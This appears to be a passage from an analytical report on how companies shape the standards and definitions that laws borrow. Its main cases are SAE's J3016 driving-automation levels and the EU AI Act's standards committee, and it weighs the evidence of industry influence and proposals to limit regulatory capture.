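Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) cites two academics, Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, who observed that the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. Earlier standards covered matters such as whether a toy would catch fire. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in standard-setting, warned that a company could "tick all the boxes" and still cause harm.

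The EU does give courts and the public some part in the process. The European Commission described the controls in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Anyone may comment on a draft standard during a public enquiry. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and required the Commission to monitor their drafting in detail. The European Parliament has less control. It can object to a standard once the Commission has published the reference, but the Commission then decides whether to withdraw that reference.

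The democratic objection would stand even if companies never abused their position. Whether they do is an empirical question, and it is easy to read too much into the evidence, because a company can sit on a committee without changing the text and can profit from text that somebody else wrote.

### The carmakers and J3016

The 2021 edition of SAE International's J3016 names the drafting committees but not their members. It does acknowledge lessons from two research projects, one European and one run by a consortium of carmakers in the United States.

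*Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*, a set of slides by Tellis, a Ford employee, lists the consortium's members as Ford, General Motors, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Toyota and Volkswagen's American arm. They started work in November 2013, partly to describe the levels of driving automation. They wanted the levels to serve as a common framework for design, customer education and regulation, and they coordinated with NHTSA.

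The consortium can take only limited credit or blame for the levels, because SAE published the first edition of J3016 just two months after the project began and had taken most of the levels from researchers at a German public body. The carmakers may well have influenced later editions. They produced a flow chart that determines a feature's level through up to five questions, such as whether the driver has to supervise, and J3016 contains a diagram for the same purpose, though this doesn't show who copied whom. The two groups also differed on some points. For example, the consortium thought it unnecessary to define "feature", the unit to which SAE assigns levels.

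The consortium also wrote safety principles for each level. At Level 2, for example, a car should not suggest to drivers that they can stop watching the road. A Level 4 system should refuse to start outside its operational design domain. J3016 has no such requirements, so a legislature that borrows only J3016 gets the categories without the carmakers' safety advice. This omission need not have been deliberate. SAE limited J3016 to definitions, and in December 2016 the consortium put its final report in a public federal docket, where any legislator could have found it.

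SAE's statement that its experts "act as individuals" is only modestly reassuring. A Ford engineer on the committee does not formally speak for Ford, but she knows its products and depends on it for her salary. J3016's guiding principles include being "consistent with current industry practice". A committee that follows this principle will tend to fit its definitions to existing products, even if no company asks it to.

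Tesla has arguably gained more than any other carmaker from laws that start at Level 3, yet it was not in the consortium. German researchers first drew the line between Levels 2 and 3, and legislators later decided to start regulating at Level 3. Tesla's benefit is therefore poor evidence that the company influenced the wording.

### Counting the EU's AI committee

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, publish no membership list for the joint committee that drafts standards for the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, tried to compile one and found 143 people. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added people whom others had named in posts and a few from sources such as conference pages.

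| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, and nearly a quarter worked for American ones. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees. The group counted consultants as industry representatives because companies may pay them to attend, and they do not have to publicly disclose their clients.

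The list is incomplete, and Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm everyone on it. The Commission told the group that the committee had more than 200 experts. If it had exactly 200, the 78 listed people from corporations and consultancies made up 39% of it, and the share could have been as high as 68% if all the missing members also came from corporations or consultancies. The group saw no reason to suspect bias in who reported their membership, but a consultant who wins clients through standards work probably has more reason to advertise it than a civil servant does.

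According to the European Commission, the committee's own figures from a questionnaire launched in March 2025 showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Yet in January 2025 the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants". The membership may have changed, or the two counts may have classified people differently, for example by treating a self-employed consultant as an "independent" in one and as part of industry in the other.

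The Commission gave no response rate for the questionnaire, and the results are on a platform that requires a login. Even there, the membership list shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which count is more accurate. The group has better evidence for its complaint about secrecy than for the claim that industry dominates.

Neither count covers the formal votes, which belong to national standards bodies. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the seats on the French body's AI committee, while civil society held 4%. On the British body's committee, two of 89 members came from civil society. A multinational can join the national body in every country where it has a branch. According to a single anonymous expert, people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions turned out to "have the same line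 manager".

### From a seat to the wording

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, is the best-documented case of companies trying to use their participation in standards committees to shape what a standard says. An expert who sat on both the international and European committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard to use ISO/IEC 42001 as the AI Act's quality management standard. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also editing the European one.

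The push failed. The European committee agreed to go through ISO 42001 line by line and depart from it where necessary. The European Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, partly because "risk" in the ISO text means risk to the organisation. According to the same expert, that meaning would have let a company weigh harm to people's rights against its own "opportunity and profit".

The argument delayed the committee by more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that big companies wanted the delay, and companies did benefit when the EU moved to postpone the Act's main duties. But the interviewees offered no proof that anyone stalled on purpose, and drafting new standards on fundamental rights would have been slow anyway.

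There is stronger evidence that industry influenced the texts the committee started from. More than a third of the European standards in progress closely resembled ISO/IEC ones. Corporate Europe Observatory could identify the editors of seven of the ISO/IEC documents, and six were corporate representatives. An editor needs the committee's agreement, but members who want something different have to argue for changes to an existing text. Shrishak said companies also submit their internal policies as contributions, because a standard close to a company's own policy is easier for that company to follow.

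### Lobbying over AI laws

Companies also lobbied the politicians who wrote the AI Act. During the negotiations, Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reported that 66% of European Parliament members' meetings on AI that year had been with corporate interests, up from 56% in 2019–22. It said that technology companies had privately and fiercely resisted any regulation of foundation models. They did not entirely succeed, because the final Act regulates these models as "general-purpose AI".

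The EU's code of practice for such models drew similar complaints. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that large technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process", according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. Model developers had workshops with the people chairing the drafting, and other interested groups could not attend them. Even so, the finished code, unlike California's law, requires signatories whose models pose systemic risk to assess harmful manipulation.

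This is good evidence of access, but weak evidence that lobbying changed any definitions. To show that it did, a researcher would have to compare the wording a company asked for with successive drafts of the law. Even a visible change may be hard to attribute. California's legislators apparently switched to SAE's Level 2 while drafting their naming rule, but the amendment alone doesn't show who asked for it.

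### Companies that lose or disagree

A definition can also hurt the industry that helped write it. California used the Level 2 definition to challenge Tesla's advertising, and SAE's 2021 definition of a minimal risk condition is stricter than the one it replaced. Companies that help draft a definition cannot always foresee how a legislature or court will use it.

Mueller and Yoo point out that chip makers, cloud providers, model developers and firms that build apps on those models have competing interests, which can stop any one group from dominating. Waymo and Tesla, for example, disagree about whether Level 2 ride services should report the same safety data as driverless ones. But companies that disagree about who should bear a cost can still all want it to be low. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the EU committee, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many participants "prefer standards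 that focus on best practice rather than enforceable requirements".

Legislatures can also reject what private drafters offer. Nevada's legislature wrote its own definition of a minimal risk condition, and a US House committee borrowed Level 3 for trucks but insisted on a human in the driver's seat. Colorado's legislature removed references to NIST and ISO from its AI law. But the new law also dropped many duties for companies, so it doesn't show that legislators will discard a borrowed text against industry's wishes.

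Public drafting would not remove the problem either. Mueller and Yoo cite a finding that industry groups had 170 times as many informal communications with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public interest groups did. An agency must at least publish its reasons, and a court can review them.

### Ways to limit capture

Mueller and Yoo's most specific proposal is to require consensus within each group of stakeholders. ISO and the IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition from "any important part of the concerned interests". Suppose civil society has 15 of a committee's 100 members, and most of those 15 object to a draft that the other 85 support. The committee could still declare a consensus if it had made a genuine effort to resolve the objections. Under the proposal, the 15 could block the draft.

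This would let civil society groups block a weak standard even when they are outnumbered, but companies could block a strict one just as easily. It would probably also slow the work, and the EU's AI standards are already late.

Mueller and Yoo also recommend support for weaker groups, more transparency and rules on conflicts of interest. They take encouragement from ICANN, the private body that manages internet domain names. It divides its policymaking bodies by type of stakeholder and draws its board members from different constituencies. People still complain that the companies that sell domain names have too much influence, but ICANN has kept working.

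The EU already pays for some groups to take part in standards work. According to the European Commission, its grants average €1.37 million a year to a consumer association and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation. These cover all their standards work, not only AI. A small-business association, which also gets EU money, leads the working group that is drafting the risk and quality management standards. But these groups have no vote, and funding doesn't remove other obstacles. One expert from a non-profit organisation told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to documents.

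A government can also choose a different standards body. The Commission left ETSI, Europe's telecommunications standards institute, out of its request for AI standards, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there.

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the European Commission to go further and impose rules like those for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would exclude companies that provide AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise. That is a fair reason not to ban these companies' experts, but a weak one for keeping their affiliations secret. Experts could declare their employers, and consultants their clients, and still serve on the committee.

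The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, ruled on the group's complaint on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She considered the Commission's review of finished standards meaningful, but suggested ways for the Commission to encourage the standards bodies to be more open. In an earlier letter (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026), she noted that the Court of Justice had not decided whether there was an overriding public interest in disclosing minutes and lists of participants.

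The Commission's review is probably the most useful of these safeguards, because officials can refuse a bad text whoever wrote it. Seven officials follow the committee's work as observers. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. A US state that adopts a NIST or SAE document usually has no comparable team.

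### Who drafts, adopts, revises and applies

Definitional power is the ability to decide whom and what a law covers by setting the meaning of its terms. It consists of several powers, which the table lists separately for a law that uses each kind of document.

| Document and law | Who drafts | Who adopts | Who revises | Who applies it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE J3016 in Nevada | SAE's volunteers, with ISO since 2018 | The legislature | SAE, but the state motor vehicle department must approve a new edition | The manufacturer, when it assigns a level |
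| NIST's framework in Montana | A federal agency, after consultation | The legislature | NIST, without state approval | The company, when it writes its risk policy |
| European standards, some based on ISO texts, under the AI Act | Experts at CEN and CENELEC | National standards bodies, then the Commission | The same bodies, and the Commission must accept the new version | The company, or an outside assessor for some systems |
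| Company frameworks under California's SB 53 | Each large developer | The developer, because the legislature requires it to publish and follow one | The developer, which must publish a justification for material changes | The developer, when it assesses its models |

Firms have the most power when they apply the text. In every row, a company usually makes the first decision about its own product or conduct, and an official may never examine that decision. Only SB 53 also lets the company draft and revise the text, including the thresholds at which its own promises take effect. Checking how manufacturers assign their levels would probably reduce industry's power more than changing who sits on SAE's committee.

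Standards bodies cannot make their own text law, so they have less power than critics sometimes suggest. They gain the most power when a legislature accepts future editions of a standard without review, a risk Montana took with NIST's framework.

Agencies can check revisions, as Nevada's motor vehicle department and the European Commission do, but only if they have staff who understand the text. Legislatures have the most formal power because they can rewrite or repeal any of these references, but they seldom do so quickly. Nevada's statute still names the 2016 edition of J3016, which was already two editions behind when SAE replaced the latest one this September.

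The public has the least power in all four columns. People can vote for legislators, comment on NIST's drafts and respond to a European public enquiry if they hear about it in time. They can also complain, as Corporate Europe Observatory did in July 2025, but it waited 16 months for a decision that left the Commission free to ignore the Ombudsman's suggestions.
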